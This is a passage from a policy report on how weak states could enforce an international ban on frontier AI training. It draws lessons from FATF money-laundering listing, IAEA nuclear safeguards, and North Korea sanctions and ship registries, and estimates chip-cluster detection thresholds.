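| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |

Over the whole experiment, 48 per cent of the agents who replied did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for no identification at all. One agent offered the apparent terrorist financier an anonymous company for an extra $25.

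Reminding agents of the rule made no significant difference, so ignorance does not seem to be the main problem. However, a later survey found that about 70 per cent of firms had not known of the standard. Offering agents extra money made them less likely to ask for certified documents. They treated the customer from a corrupt country no more strictly than the Norwegian customer, although the FATF's guidance calls for more care with customers from corrupt countries.

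Agents who did not reply may have been politely refusing. To check, the researchers wrote to them again, asking only whether they were still in business. About nine in ten ignored that e-mail too, so most of the silence was not caution. But caution probably explains why the e-mail suggesting terrorism went unanswered 13 percentage points more often than the baseline e-mail, since the researchers had assigned the e-mails to agents at random.

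In the United States, the researchers also tried a version that mentioned the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority. The share of agents who would set up a company without any identification fell from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent. Mentioning the FATF had no significant effect there. American agents had evidently heard of the IRS and knew that it could take action against them.

### Why small havens did better than the United States

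Tax havens have a reputation for secrecy, but it was harder to get an untraceable company there than in rich countries. Findley and colleagues express this as the number of agents that a customer would have to approach, on average, before one offered a company without asking for identification:

number of approaches = 1 / share of e-mails that got such an offer

A customer had to approach about 25 agents in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich ones to be offered an untraceable shell company. No agent in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered one. Such companies were easier to get from specialised incorporation firms in the United States than from agents in any other country except Kenya. Only ten of the 1,722 firms in the American sample asked for certified documents. When an American radio journalist bought one company in Belize and another in Delaware, only the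 firm in Belize asked for identification, according to Good Authority's *For research we pretended to be crooks and terrorists*.

Findley and colleagues conclude that the rule cannot be very expensive to enforce, since poor countries did better than rich ones. A later analysis of part of the data, by Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, makes that harder to accept:

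| Where the agent was | Asked for no identification | Asked for certified identification | Did not reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax havens | 4.8% | 36.5% | 33.5% |
| Rich (OECD) countries | 13.1% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Developing countries | 7.9% | 9.6% | 55.5% |

Agents in developing countries were more likely than those in rich ones to ask for some identification, but they were the least likely to ask for what the rule requires. Many asked for an ordinary copy of a passport, which is easy to fake.

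The havens did better partly because they had more to lose. Setting up companies is a large part of their economies, they have little power to resist the FATF, and being put on its list could drive their customers away. The United States has no such worry, because few banks could stop dealing with it. The havens' governments were also able to enforce the rules. Several countries that license the agents who set up companies and check their files had almost perfect records, whereas the United States did not license them.

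Havens such as Jersey and the Cayman Islands are small and fairly rich, with officials who know the business well. They are exposed to pressure, but they are not weak in the sense that matters for a ban. Their record shows that the threat of blacklisting can make a competent government enforce a rule it might otherwise have neglected. In poor countries, by contrast, when the e-mail mentioned the FATF's rule, the share of agents who did not reply rose from 51 to 65 per cent, and the share who asked for certified documents did not change significantly.

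The FATF's own scores predicted little of this behaviour. Allred and colleagues compared countries' scores on three relevant recommendations with what agents in those countries did. Scores on two of the recommendations predicted nothing, and scores on the third, which covers company ownership, explained less than 4 per cent of the variation. Newer scores may predict better, because the experiment took place in 2011 and 2012 and used scores from an earlier round, before the FATF scored effectiveness separately. In 2022 the FATF also agreed that every country should have a register of company owners or something equivalent.

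### South Africa's 32 months on the list

The FATF took South Africa, Nigeria, Mozambique and Burkina Faso off its grey list in October 2025. South Africa's parliament had rushed through changes to several laws in late 2022 to avoid being listed, but the FATF listed the country anyway in February 2023.

South Africa's action plan had 22 items, and many required more than legislation. The country had to show a sustained increase in investigations and prosecutions of serious money laundering and of terrorist financing. Its authorities also had to be able to find out quickly who owned a company. South Africa opened a register of company owners in 2023, and the FATF sent a team to the country before agreeing to remove it from the list. These steps are better evidence of real change than a new statute would be, though nobody knows whether criminals now launder less money there.

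If Lagarda and Verastegui's average held for South Africa, whose economy produces roughly $400 billion a year, listing would have initially reduced inflows by between $1.3 billion and $2.6 billion a quarter, and inflows would not have fully recovered after it left the list. South Africa could draw on experienced prosecutors, a large tax service and sophisticated banks. Burkina Faso, where the government was fighting an insurgency, had far fewer resources, yet it left the list on the same day as South Africa. Either outside pressure can achieve a great deal even in a state that weak, or the FATF accepts less from countries with less capacity.

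### What a list of unreliable chip hosts could do

The enforcers of an AI ban could copy this method. The Technical Body in MIRI's draft could publish a list of countries whose chip registers don't match the manufacturers' deliveries. Chip makers, cloud companies and lenders would then decide for themselves whether to keep doing business there. To give them a reason to care, as banks have, their home countries would have to impose penalties. They might then act as quickly as Nvidia reportedly did in Southeast Asia.

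Such a list would be most effective against a country, such as Malaysia, that depends on hosting data centres for foreigners and has enough officials to inspect them. A country with few data centres would have less to fear from chip suppliers, but it would also have fewer chips to hide. The list would do little to restrain the United States or China, because under the MIRI draft either could veto a finding against itself.

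Compliance with an AI ban would in one respect be easier to check than compliance with money-laundering rules. Nobody knows how much money criminals launder, so the FATF has to judge effectiveness from signs such as the number of prosecutions. Manufacturers know how many chips they have sold, and inspectors can count how many are in the racks, so a government could not satisfy inspectors with only a new law and a new study of its risks.

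But listing is slow. South Africa took 32 months to get off the grey list. In that time, on MIRI's assumptions, a hidden cluster of 100 H100s could do about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times the draft's limit for a training run. A ban also could not safely skip the smallest economies, as the FATF sometimes does, because any of them could hold a warehouse with 1,000 chips.

A listing often harms people who have no power to end it. Morse describes Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks and now have one, which can charge more. For a time, no bank was willing to serve Vanuatu or Nauru. Stricter capital rules and the general cost of checking customers also contributed to this, but Morse doubts that FATF members foresaw their list's effect when they began. Private companies can also stay away long after a government has done what the FATF asked. If cloud companies reacted the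 same way to a chip list, a poor country's hospitals and universities could lose services unrelated to superintelligence because a ministry had no engineers to send to one building.

Suppliers could limit the damage by judging each site separately. Morse mentions a German company that helps banks assess individual foreign banks, so that its clients need not avoid a whole country. A chip maker could likewise refuse to supply an operator whose count is wrong and keep supplying the others. However, threatening to blacklist a country does not train anyone to do the counting.

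## Nuclear safeguards in states with few inspectors and little material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks countries' counts of their uranium and plutonium and trains their officials to make them. By June 2025 it had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Only about thirty countries run nuclear power stations. Most of the others have little nuclear material, and many have few people who know how to measure it.

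### The state counts first

Under the usual agreement, a government that has renounced nuclear weapons must account for all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. NTI, an American research organisation, lists measurement by the state's own accounting system as the first step. The operator of each reactor, laboratory or warehouse keeps records of the material there. A national authority collects these records and sends them to the IAEA, first as a full list and then as reports of each change. Inspectors compare the reports with the operator's books, count and measure some of the material, and leave seals and cameras so that they don't have to recheck everything at the next visit.

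The basic sum is simple:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

In a plant that processes powders or liquids, the difference between recorded and measured material is hardly ever zero, because some material sticks to the pipes and measurements are imprecise. The IAEA has to work out whether the difference is larger than these causes would explain. Chips are easier to account for because an inspector can count them exactly. In Malaysia, the same calculation leaves about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips unexplained.

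IAEA inspectors depend on the state at nearly every step. The state has to pass a law that makes operators report, notice what comes over the border, and get the inspectors safely to the site. The IAEA acknowledges that its effectiveness depends "to a large extent" on these national systems. In a brief on its aid programme, it says that many states have limited laws and too little expertise and money, and that some national authorities lack the legal power to do their job.

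The IAEA's own staff cannot make up for a shortage of national inspectors everywhere. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). But it has equipment in only 59 states, and in the other 130 or so it relies on occasional visits, satellite pictures, trade data and the government's own reports.

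### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material in time for other governments to react. A significant quantity is roughly enough material that someone might be able to make a bomb from it, after allowing for losses in processing. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion sooner if the material could be turned into a weapon faster.

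A training run has no natural equivalent of a bomb's worth of plutonium, but the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty can stand in for one. If an H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, as Scher and colleagues assume, a run of that size takes

10²⁴ / (10¹⁵ × 86,400) ≈ 11,600 chip-days

or about 32 years on one chip. The last column of the table divides this figure by the IAEA's detection times.

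| Material | Significant quantity | Time for detection | H100s that could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month | 390 |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month | 390 |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months | 130 |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 1 year | 32 |

Monthly inspections would therefore be frequent enough only for clusters of fewer than about 390 chips. Larger clusters would need permanent monitoring. The IAEA needs to check natural uranium only once a year because turning it into a weapon requires a reactor or an enrichment plant. Chips can be used without any comparable processing.

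The IAEA's estimates of how much nuclear material a bomb requires have barely changed in decades. They may be too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium, but the amount required is not shrinking each year. If AI training efficiency triples annually, as Scher and colleagues assume, the largest chip cluster that monthly inspections could catch before it finished a prohibited training run would shrink from 390 chips this year to 130 the next.

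### States with almost nothing to declare

In the 1970s it seemed wasteful to impose full safeguards on a country with a few grams of uranium in a hospital. From 1974 the IAEA offered such states a Small Quantities Protocol, which suspended most of their duties. A state qualified if it had less than ten tonnes of natural uranium, less than a kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium, and no nuclear material in a facility such as a reactor. Around a hundred states have one today.

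The original text suspended even the initial list of material and the IAEA's right to inspect, so the IAEA had to take a government's word that it had almost no nuclear material. The IAEA first pointed this out in its safeguards report for 2003. According to VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, the IAEA's Board of Governors decided in 2005 that the protocol weakened the system because it was too easy to get and suspended too much. Under the revised text, a state must submit the initial list, admit inspectors, and tell the IAEA if it decides to build a nuclear facility. States that have a facility or plan one no longer qualify.

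Each state had to accept the revision by an exchange of letters. By June 2025, twenty years later, 86 states had the revised protocol and 13 still had the old one. The IAEA now refuses to draw any conclusion about whether those 13 keep their promises. Some still had the old protocol a year later, and the European Union complained about this in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (EEAS, 2026).

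Lack of technical capacity is a poor explanation for a twenty-year delay, because signing a letter doesn't require engineers. A small foreign ministry may have had more urgent things to do. But Saudi Arabia, which is rich and wants nuclear power, also kept the old protocol until the year before that count.

The drafters of an AI ban would also be tempted to excuse countries that have no large data centres from declaring their chips and accepting checks. This would save little work, because a government with no chips could declare that in an afternoon. If it had to do so and let somebody check, a cluster that appeared later would contradict its declaration. Without that declaration, nobody could tell whether the cluster was new.

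### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Even a full safeguards agreement had a large gap, which Iraq exploited in the 1980s. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was working to enrich uranium for weapons in other buildings on the same site and in secret plants elsewhere. The inspectors could in practice visit only the places Iraq had declared. The extent of the programme became clear after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

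The state that cheated had thousands of trained staff and plenty of money. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which states may accept on top of their safeguards agreements. Those that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines, some research that uses no nuclear material, and workshops that make parts for enrichment plants. Inspectors can visit at short notice, usually 24 hours, and wipe surfaces with cloths to pick up microscopic particles of uranium.

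By June 2025, 144 states had the protocol in force and 47 states with safeguards agreements did not. The IAEA has concluded that all nuclear material is in peaceful use in 75 of the 138 states that have both the protocol and a full safeguards agreement, and it is still evaluating the other 63. The protocol gives weak authorities more work, because they have to find out about workshops and research projects they previously had no reason to know about. The rules on AI research in MIRI's draft would create similar work.

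Suppliers could insist on the protocol as a condition of sale, but they do not always want to. The United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia in July 2026 that does not require the protocol, according to Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reports that inspectors could arrive with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has defended the deal and thinks that further powers now in preparation will come close to the protocol. Until those powers exist, inspections would not cover undeclared sites, which is the gap that Iraq used.

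### Lost drums and a hidden reactor

In March 2023 IAEA inspectors reached a warehouse in southern Libya, in territory the government did not control. Libya had declared a stock of uranium concentrate, a powder made from ore, at the site. Ten drums containing about 2.5 tonnes were missing. The inspectors had postponed the visit from the previous year because the area was unsafe. When the news became public, forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar, the commander who held the region, announced that they had found the drums a few kilometres away. Inspectors returned that month and accounted for most of the uranium.

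The missing drums held a quarter of a significant quantity, and nobody could have made a bomb from their contents without an enrichment plant. Libya had cheated before, running a secret weapons programme until 2003, but this loss looks like a failure to guard a building. The government had declared the drums, so the inspectors knew exactly what to look for, and nobody obstructed their return.

Ukraine is a clearer case of incapacity. Its nuclear authority is skilled but can do little in territory held by a foreign army. According to the European Union's statement, conditions outside Ukraine's control prevented the IAEA from verifying some of the country's declared material in 2025. The IAEA did not draw its strongest conclusion about Ukraine, but it found no sign of misuse.

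Syria had one declared reactor, a 30-kilowatt Chinese research model near Damascus that stayed under safeguards throughout, according to Nuclear Engineering International. It was also building a much larger one in the eastern desert, with help from North Korea. Israeli jets destroyed that reactor in 2007, when it was nearly complete. The Syrian government denied that it had been a reactor, cleared the ruins and put up a new building. It let inspectors visit once, in 2008. They found particles of processed uranium, but the government refused to let them return to investigate.

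The proof came only after Bashar al-Assad lost power in late 2024. In July 2026, the new government told the IAEA about a store of nuclear material, and inspectors visited in August. They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them as fuel rods (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*). That is more than seven significant quantities. Grossi told reporters that the reactor was of a type that could quickly produce material for weapons, and the fuel for it had been made in Syria, according to Murphy (2026) of Reuters. The IAEA's board closed the case on 9 September, after almost two decades (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria’s past secret nuclear*).

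Syria's new authorities had taken over a country wrecked by civil war, and surely had fewer nuclear experts than Assad had in 2007. They still settled the matter in about two months, because they wanted to and the IAEA supplied the expertise. Inspectors may find it easier to verify compliance by a weak government that lets them go where they like than by a stronger one that doesn't.

At first, these cases could look alike to the IAEA, since uranium was either missing or somewhere it shouldn't have been. The government's next actions were the best guide to its intentions, but judging by them takes time. Syria kept inspectors waiting for 18 years, while a government that has trained a forbidden model would need only a few weeks to erase the logs.

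### What COMPASS has achieved

In 2020 the IAEA launched COMPASS, a programme for states that are willing but unable to implement safeguards. It assesses what a national authority lacks, then works with it for about two years on its rules, staff and equipment. After a pilot phase, the first regular cycle began in January 2024 with Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana. In the year to June 2025 the programme ran 20 activities in these countries, including two reviews of regulations, two national training courses and a mock inspection. Seventeen governments and the European Commission support it. The IAEA had completed the cycle by November 2026.

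These figures count activities and don't show that the four countries now keep better accounts. The most specific evidence of an effect comes from Malaysia, an earlier participant. An official at its nuclear regulator, quoted on the IAEA's *COMPASS* page, credits two years of the programme with revised safeguards regulations, technical guidelines, licence conditions and better training. She is not a neutral judge, but an outsider could check these changes. So the nuclear regulator of a country that kept no register of AI chips improved its control of uranium fairly quickly, with help. This fits the research that Hanson and Sigman cite on how much capacity can vary between agencies of the same state.

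COMPASS takes on four countries per cycle. At that rate, covering every state with a Small Quantities Protocol would take about 25 cycles, or more than fifty years, though most of these states hardly need it because they have so little nuclear material to count. Ordinary training reaches more people. The IAEA taught 358 experts from 147 states in the year to June 2025, an average of between two and three per state. A small authority that relies on three trained people can lose what it gained if two of them leave for better jobs.

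A programme like this for chips could be simpler, because officials would not have to handle radioactive material or measure it in a laboratory. But it would have to start years before a ban took effect. MIRI's draft gives governments 120 days to find and consolidate their clusters, while COMPASS started its first regular cycle four years after its launch.

### Inspectors shared between countries

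Where a national authority is weak or distrusted, a regional one could do part of its job. The oldest is Euratom, which six Western European countries founded by a treaty signed in 1957. Inspectors employed by the European Commission check civil nuclear material throughout the European Union, dealing directly with the companies. They can go wherever the material is and talk to anyone who handles it. If a company breaks the rules, the Commission can cut off its nuclear material or, with the agreement of the member state concerned, put it under outside management for up to four months. In 1990 it put a German fuel manufacturer, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, under outside management for exporting uranium without declaring it.

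The Brazilian–Argentine agency ABACC began work in the early 1990s. Each country had secretly developed a way to enrich uranium, and each worried about the other. Under ABACC, Brazilian experts inspect Argentine plants and Argentine experts inspect Brazilian ones. An inspector from a rival country has good reason to look carefully, and the host's ministers cannot transfer or dismiss her, as politicians did with loan officers in Pakistan. The IAEA also checks both countries, which matters because the two could collude. The agency has gained technical standing, and in three states the IAEA has been using a sampling method named after ABACC.

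Neither Euratom nor ABACC is evidence that a group of weak states could pool its inspectors successfully. Euratom's members are mostly rich, and Brazil and Argentina, which had strong nuclear industries before ABACC existed, lacked trust more than skill. Africa has a regional nuclear commission, AFCONE, which runs training events with Finland's nuclear authority but has no inspectorate comparable to Euratom's.

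A regional inspectorate for chips would let even poor countries share scarce engineers. A dozen engineers could count the clusters in ten countries that have only a few each, whereas ten separate agencies might each struggle to hire one engineer. Member countries would first have to let foreign inspectors into private data centres. The six founders of Euratom agreed to such access for nuclear plants before most of them had any power stations to protect.

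### Taking the material away

The surest way to protect dangerous material in a weak state is to remove it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Kazakhstan had about 580 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than 20 significant quantities, in a metals factory at Ust-Kamenogorsk, secured by little more than a padlock. Kazakhstan told the United States about the uranium, and in the autumn of 1994 an American team of about thirty spent several weeks packing it. Three military transport planes then flew it to the United States. The Americans paid for the operation and compensated Kazakhstan in money and goods, with estimates ranging from about $10 million to nearly $30 million.

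Ghana and Nigeria each had a small Chinese research reactor of the same type as Syria's declared one, with a core of about one kilogram of highly enriched uranium. China took back Ghana's core in 2017 and Nigeria's in 2018. The United States paid for much of the work in Ghana, and the IAEA coordinated it. The Nigerian operation cost about $5.5 million, paid mainly by the United States, with contributions from Britain and Norway.

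Removing Nigeria's uranium cost perhaps a hundred times as much per kilogram as removing Kazakhstan's, because planes, guards, containers and permits are expensive even for a small shipment. One kilogram is only about a twenty-fifth of a significant quantity, so the immediate danger was modest. But these operations permanently ended the need to guard weapons-grade fuel, and both countries kept their reactors, which now run on uranium of too low a grade for a bomb.

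Under a ban, countries could similarly exchange their chips for remote access to monitored clusters abroad. At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s cost about $31 million, slightly more than the highest estimate of what Kazakhstan received, and second-hand ones would presumably be cheaper. Kazakhstan could not have made another 580 kilograms of uranium to sell, but a country that received a good price for 1,000 chips might import 1,000 more. An offer to buy chips would therefore be safe only if suppliers had already stopped deliveries.

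### Where uranium is a good model for chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency that would monitor how governments regulate the most advanced AI. Only states that the agency certified could import the best chips. This resembles the nuclear bargain, in which states accept safeguards in exchange for access to civilian technology.

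Belfield finds the chip supply chain even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Nuclear suppliers jointly control a list of goods that have both civilian and military uses, and each has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in making AI chips are done by only one to three companies. A weak state can therefore leave more of the enforcement to suppliers for AI chips than for nuclear equipment, provided the suppliers' governments are stricter than the United States has been with Saudi Arabia.

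But Belfield's argument concerns the largest training runs. He thought that by 2030 such a run might take 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power. Even a weak state could not overlook a site that size, and only five to ten companies would need watching. MIRI's limit on training compute is 200,000 times lower. Belfield also considers his case much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, make such concentration unnecessary. Nuclear safeguards are therefore a better model for regulating the largest AI projects than for enforcing a ban that has to detect a few hundred chips in a warehouse.

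### Where the comparison fails

Highly enriched uranium and plutonium have very few civilian users, so a customs officer who finds either knows that something is wrong. AI chips, by contrast, sell in the millions to banks, hospitals, film studios and universities. A crate of them is suspicious only if its papers are false, as they were at Kuala Lumpur's airport.

The IAEA also saves effort by concentrating on states that could build a bomb soon. It sorts routes to a weapon into those that would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer, and puts most of its effort into the shortest. A country without reactors or enrichment plants would usually need years, which is one reason the IAEA can manage with so little equipment in so many places. A country without chips has no comparable delay, because if it can buy 1,000 H100s, it could reach MIRI's limit twelve days after they arrive.

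Uranium also leaves physical traces. Uranium particles in the Syrian desert survived an air raid and a deliberate clean-up, and the fuel was still in storage 19 years later. A chip used for a forbidden computation is physically the same as one used to forecast the weather, so the evidence is in logs and files, which the owner can delete.

A trained model is also easy to copy. When the last plane left Kazakhstan with the uranium, the factory no longer had it. The weights of a large model fit on a few disks, so inspectors who confiscate one cannot know whether its owner has another copy. Enforcers would therefore have to stop a training run before it finished, whereas the IAEA can still do useful work long after uranium has gone missing. In Libya, the danger from the missing drums ended when soldiers found them. If somebody stole 1,000 chips from a warehouse there and returned them all a month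 later, the thief could already have used them to train a forbidden model.

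## North Korea sanctions and ship registries: duties that many states never carried out

Governments accept nuclear safeguards by agreement, and the safeguards come with inspectors. The UN Security Council can impose a duty on every country at once, but it has no staff of its own to carry that duty out. Every government therefore has to enforce the Council's sanctions on North Korea at home, whether or not it sees a reason to, as it would have to enforce a worldwide ban on AI development.

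The UN Security Council passed ten resolutions against North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes between 2006 and 2017. North Korea fired more than 120 ballistic missiles in the same period, according to the first report of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of governments that now monitors the sanctions. The UN Charter requires all members to carry out such resolutions. Each government must first turn them into national law. Its customs officers must then recognise banned machine parts, its banks must notice when a customer works for a North Korean firm, its police must find North Korean workers who should have gone home, and its ship registry must remove ships that North Korea controls.

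Most poor countries gain little from enforcing the sanctions, because North Korea doesn't threaten them and its builders and doctors are cheap to hire. The Security Council provided no fund to pay for customs officers or police. It asked governments to report in writing on what they had done, but many never sent a report. Only the Panel of Experts, a small team of investigators that the Council set up in 2009, had the job of checking. The panel could ask questions and publish the answers, but it could not search a building or compel anyone to reply.

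### Namibia's munitions factory

In 2018 the UN Panel of Experts described banned military projects from Africa to the Asia-Pacific. One of the best documented involved Namibia.

Mansudae Overseas Projects is a North Korean state company that builds monuments and government buildings abroad. The Panel reported in early 2016 that North Korea's main arms dealer, KOMID, had done business in Namibia until early 2015 and had built a munitions factory at Leopard Valley, near the capital. The Panel found that KOMID had either worked with Mansudae or used its name, according to New Era's *Namibia offers full explanation to UN… As govt terminates Korean contracts*. Namibia had told the Panel that Mansudae was working on a military academy and a new headquarters for the defence ministry, but denied knowing of any link between the two companies.

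Namibia's government at first rejected the Panel's report. A week later the deputy prime minister, Netumbo Nandi-Ndaitwah, confirmed that North Koreans had built the factory (Defense News' *Namibia confirms North Korean built arms and ammunition factory* (2016)). The foreign ministry then told NK News that Namibia was cutting ties with both companies. But in October 2017 the Panel's coordinator, Hugh Griffiths, complained that Namibia had left specific questions unanswered for more than a year. The government replied that it had ended the contracts and would not revive them while the sanctions lasted (Africanews' *Namibia denies claims that it is maintaining ties with North Korea* (2017)).

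Lack of capacity explains little of this. The Namibian state was itself the customer for these projects, so it didn't need customs inspections to detect them. A small foreign ministry may not have known who was behind Mansudae, but Griffiths thought the factory clearly broke sanctions that were nearly a decade old. Chayes and Chayes point out that even a poor state can refrain from doing something itself, and Namibia's duty was largely of that kind. Angola likewise ended all its contracts with Mansudae on the president's orders, according to NK News' *Angola terminates “all contracts” with North Korea’s Mansudae company*.

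The UN Panel of Experts had no power to punish Namibia, but its report named a place and two companies, which was enough to get an admission within a week. Ending the contracts took longer, and getting full answers took longer still. Publicity did not resolve the problem across the region either, since the Panel was still investigating Mansudae and North Korean workers in sub-Saharan Africa in 2021.

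A ban on AI development could work in a similar way where the government itself owns the forbidden cluster. A defence ministry that has ordered 1,000 chips from abroad already knows where they are, but outsiders need somebody who can find out about the order and publish it.

### Workers who should have left by 2019

The ban on North Korean workers requires more policing. In 2017 the Council barred governments from letting North Koreans earn money on their territory, and gave them two years to send home workers already there. North Korea takes 80 to 90 per cent of the workers' wages and uses some of the money to pay for weapons.

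MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that these workers still earned North Korea $450 million to $800 million in 2025. The table shows its estimates of where they are. The third row is the total minus China and Russia.

| Host | North Korean workers |
|---|---|
| China | 20,000–70,000 |
| Russia | 15,000–30,000 |
| At least 15 other countries | about 600–1,300 |
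| Total | 35,600–101,280 |

China and Russia therefore host some 98 or 99 per cent of the workers. Both countries have strong police forces and voted for the ban. China evidently can send workers home, since it returned between 10,000 and 20,000 from 2023 to 2025, but about 10,000 new ones arrived in the year to January 2026. Russia has disguised workers as students by giving them student visas, and has put some to work building military drones.

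*Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (Greig, 2026) lists the other hosts, which include Cambodia, Mongolia and ten African countries. These hosts average perhaps 40 to 85 North Korean workers each. This may be an undercount, because the Monitoring Team relies on its members' intelligence and on public information, both of which are likely to be scarcer for Niger than for the Chinese border. But the true number would have to be at least ten times higher for weak states to be a large part of the problem.

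A small group of workers can still earn a lot of money. The average North Korean worker in Russia earns about $7,500 a year, while a North Korean IT worker there or in China may earn up to $10,000 a month. At those rates, ten programmers in a flat could earn as much as 160 builders, and the police would be much less likely to notice them. Local officials would similarly find it harder to detect 100 chips than 10,000.

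Some states have acted on specific accusations. In October 2025, the Monitoring Team published a report on IT workers that named people and companies. According to Greig, Argentina then froze some assets of a woman it suspects of laundering the workers' pay, and Pakistan opened a case against an alleged forger of identity documents. Laos set up a national committee and confirmed that 19 of the people named had entered the country in 2018 and 2019. It said that all of them had left by 2025, and it denied that several of the companies existed. None of these governments needed a large inspectorate, because foreigners had already done the investigating.

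Before publishing its 2026 report, the MSMT sent warnings to 35 countries. The report included replies that contained new information, and the MSMT offered to publicise the efforts of governments that investigate or send workers home. A similar warning before a chip register's errors became public would give an honest but disorganised ministry a chance to correct them, though it would also give a dishonest ministry time to move the chips.

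### The veto that ended the Panel

The Panel needed the Council to renew its mandate each year. Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024, and the Panel closed on 30 April. By then Russia was cooperating with North Korea in the war against Ukraine, and the Panel's last report had documented sanctions evasion by North Korea and its partners. 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024) judged that the Panel "witnessed too much and had to be silenced". China and Russia have argued for easing the sanctions because of the harm they do to ordinary North Koreans, but closing the Panel did not ease them. Every government still had the same duties, with no UN investigators to report on how it carried them out.

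In October 2024 eleven governments set up the Monitoring Team as a substitute. They include the United States, South Korea, Japan, France and Britain. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) gives the dates of its first two reports, and the third followed in September 2026:

| Report | Subject |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Military cooperation between North Korea and Russia |
| October 2025 | Hacking and IT workers |
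| September 2026 | Workers abroad |

The Monitoring Team's second report estimated that North Korea stole at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, including $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit (Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*). The team's findings have been useful, but it has reported less often than the Panel, which did so twice a year, and nearly fifteen months passed between the Panel's last report and the team's first.

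The Monitoring Team consists of the United States and its close partners. According to Security Council Report, some Council members seem to feel that its reports carry less authority than the Panel's did. This matters most in countries that want good relations with both sides. Namibia might have found it easier to ignore eleven Western-aligned governments than a body appointed by the Security Council. But Laos and Pakistan did respond to the Monitoring Team, so a UN mandate is evidently not essential for getting states to respond.

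The Council remains divided. In August 2026 its committee on the North Korea sanctions had no chair, because members could not agree on who should chair each committee. In late October the eleven governments and the European Union again called for enforcement, and North Korea called their statement a "strategic failure" (The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026)). The IAEA's director general estimated in April that North Korea had "a few dozen" warheads.

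The damage that the American and Chinese vetoes in MIRI's draft treaty could do depends on whether the monitor's mandate expires by default. The Panel's mandate did, so one hostile government could end it by vetoing renewal. If a monitor's mandate instead continues until the Council votes to end it, any member with a veto can keep it from being closed. A hostile member could still veto particular inspections or stop paying its share of the budget, but the foreign inspectors already working in weak states could carry on.

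### Flags for rent

Ship registries show what can happen when a weak state hands a duty to a private company. Every ship on the high seas needs a nationality, and under the law of the sea the country whose flag it flies must control it. "Open" registries accept ships whose owners have little or no connection with the country. Many small states hire a company to run theirs, and the state takes a share of the fees.

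An outside company can run a ship registry for a state that barely functions, supplying the clerks, computers and inspectors that the government lacks. American companies have run Liberia's registry, one of the largest in the world, from offices in the United States for decades, including during the country's civil wars. But a registry company earns money from each ship it accepts, so it may not look very hard for reasons to refuse one.

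Since 2022 Russia has relied on a "shadow fleet" of ageing tankers to carry oil despite Western sanctions. Other old tankers carry Iranian oil, and some carried Venezuelan oil. The United States, the European Union and Britain imposed the sanctions on Russian oil without the UN, so countries such as Cameroon have no UN duty to enforce them. The trade still tests whether a registry knows what its ships are doing. In *Flags of inconvenience* (2025), an analyst at CREA, a research group that tracks Russian energy exports, argues that the operators exploit the "capacity limitations of economically weak nations". CREA found that six registries had flagged no Russian oil tankers before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By September 2025 they had 162 shadow vessels between them, according to The Maritime Executive's *Russia's Shadow Fleet Increases False Flags to Evade Sanctions*.

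Western governments pressed the registries to remove such ships, and several did, including those of Gabon, the Cook Islands, Barbados, Comoros and Gambia (Sea and Job's *A Structural Shift in Russia's Shadow Fleet*). Many owners then operated their ships without a real flag, and more than 300 tankers in the sanctioned oil trades moved to fraudulent flags during 2025.

A fraudulent registry needs only a convincing website, forged certificates and somebody to pose as an official. It can use the name of a country that has no international ship registry (The Maritime Executive, *Tackling Fraudulent Registries Together*, 2026). One website offered registration under the authority of Matthew Island, an uninhabited rock in the Pacific. Shipping Tribune reports that landlocked Malawi discovered a fake Malawi Ship Registry and reported it to Interpol, and that the number of ships falsely flying its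 flag then fell from 27 to eight. Malawi had no ships of its own to inspect, but it could still act because it only had to tell others that the certificates were false.

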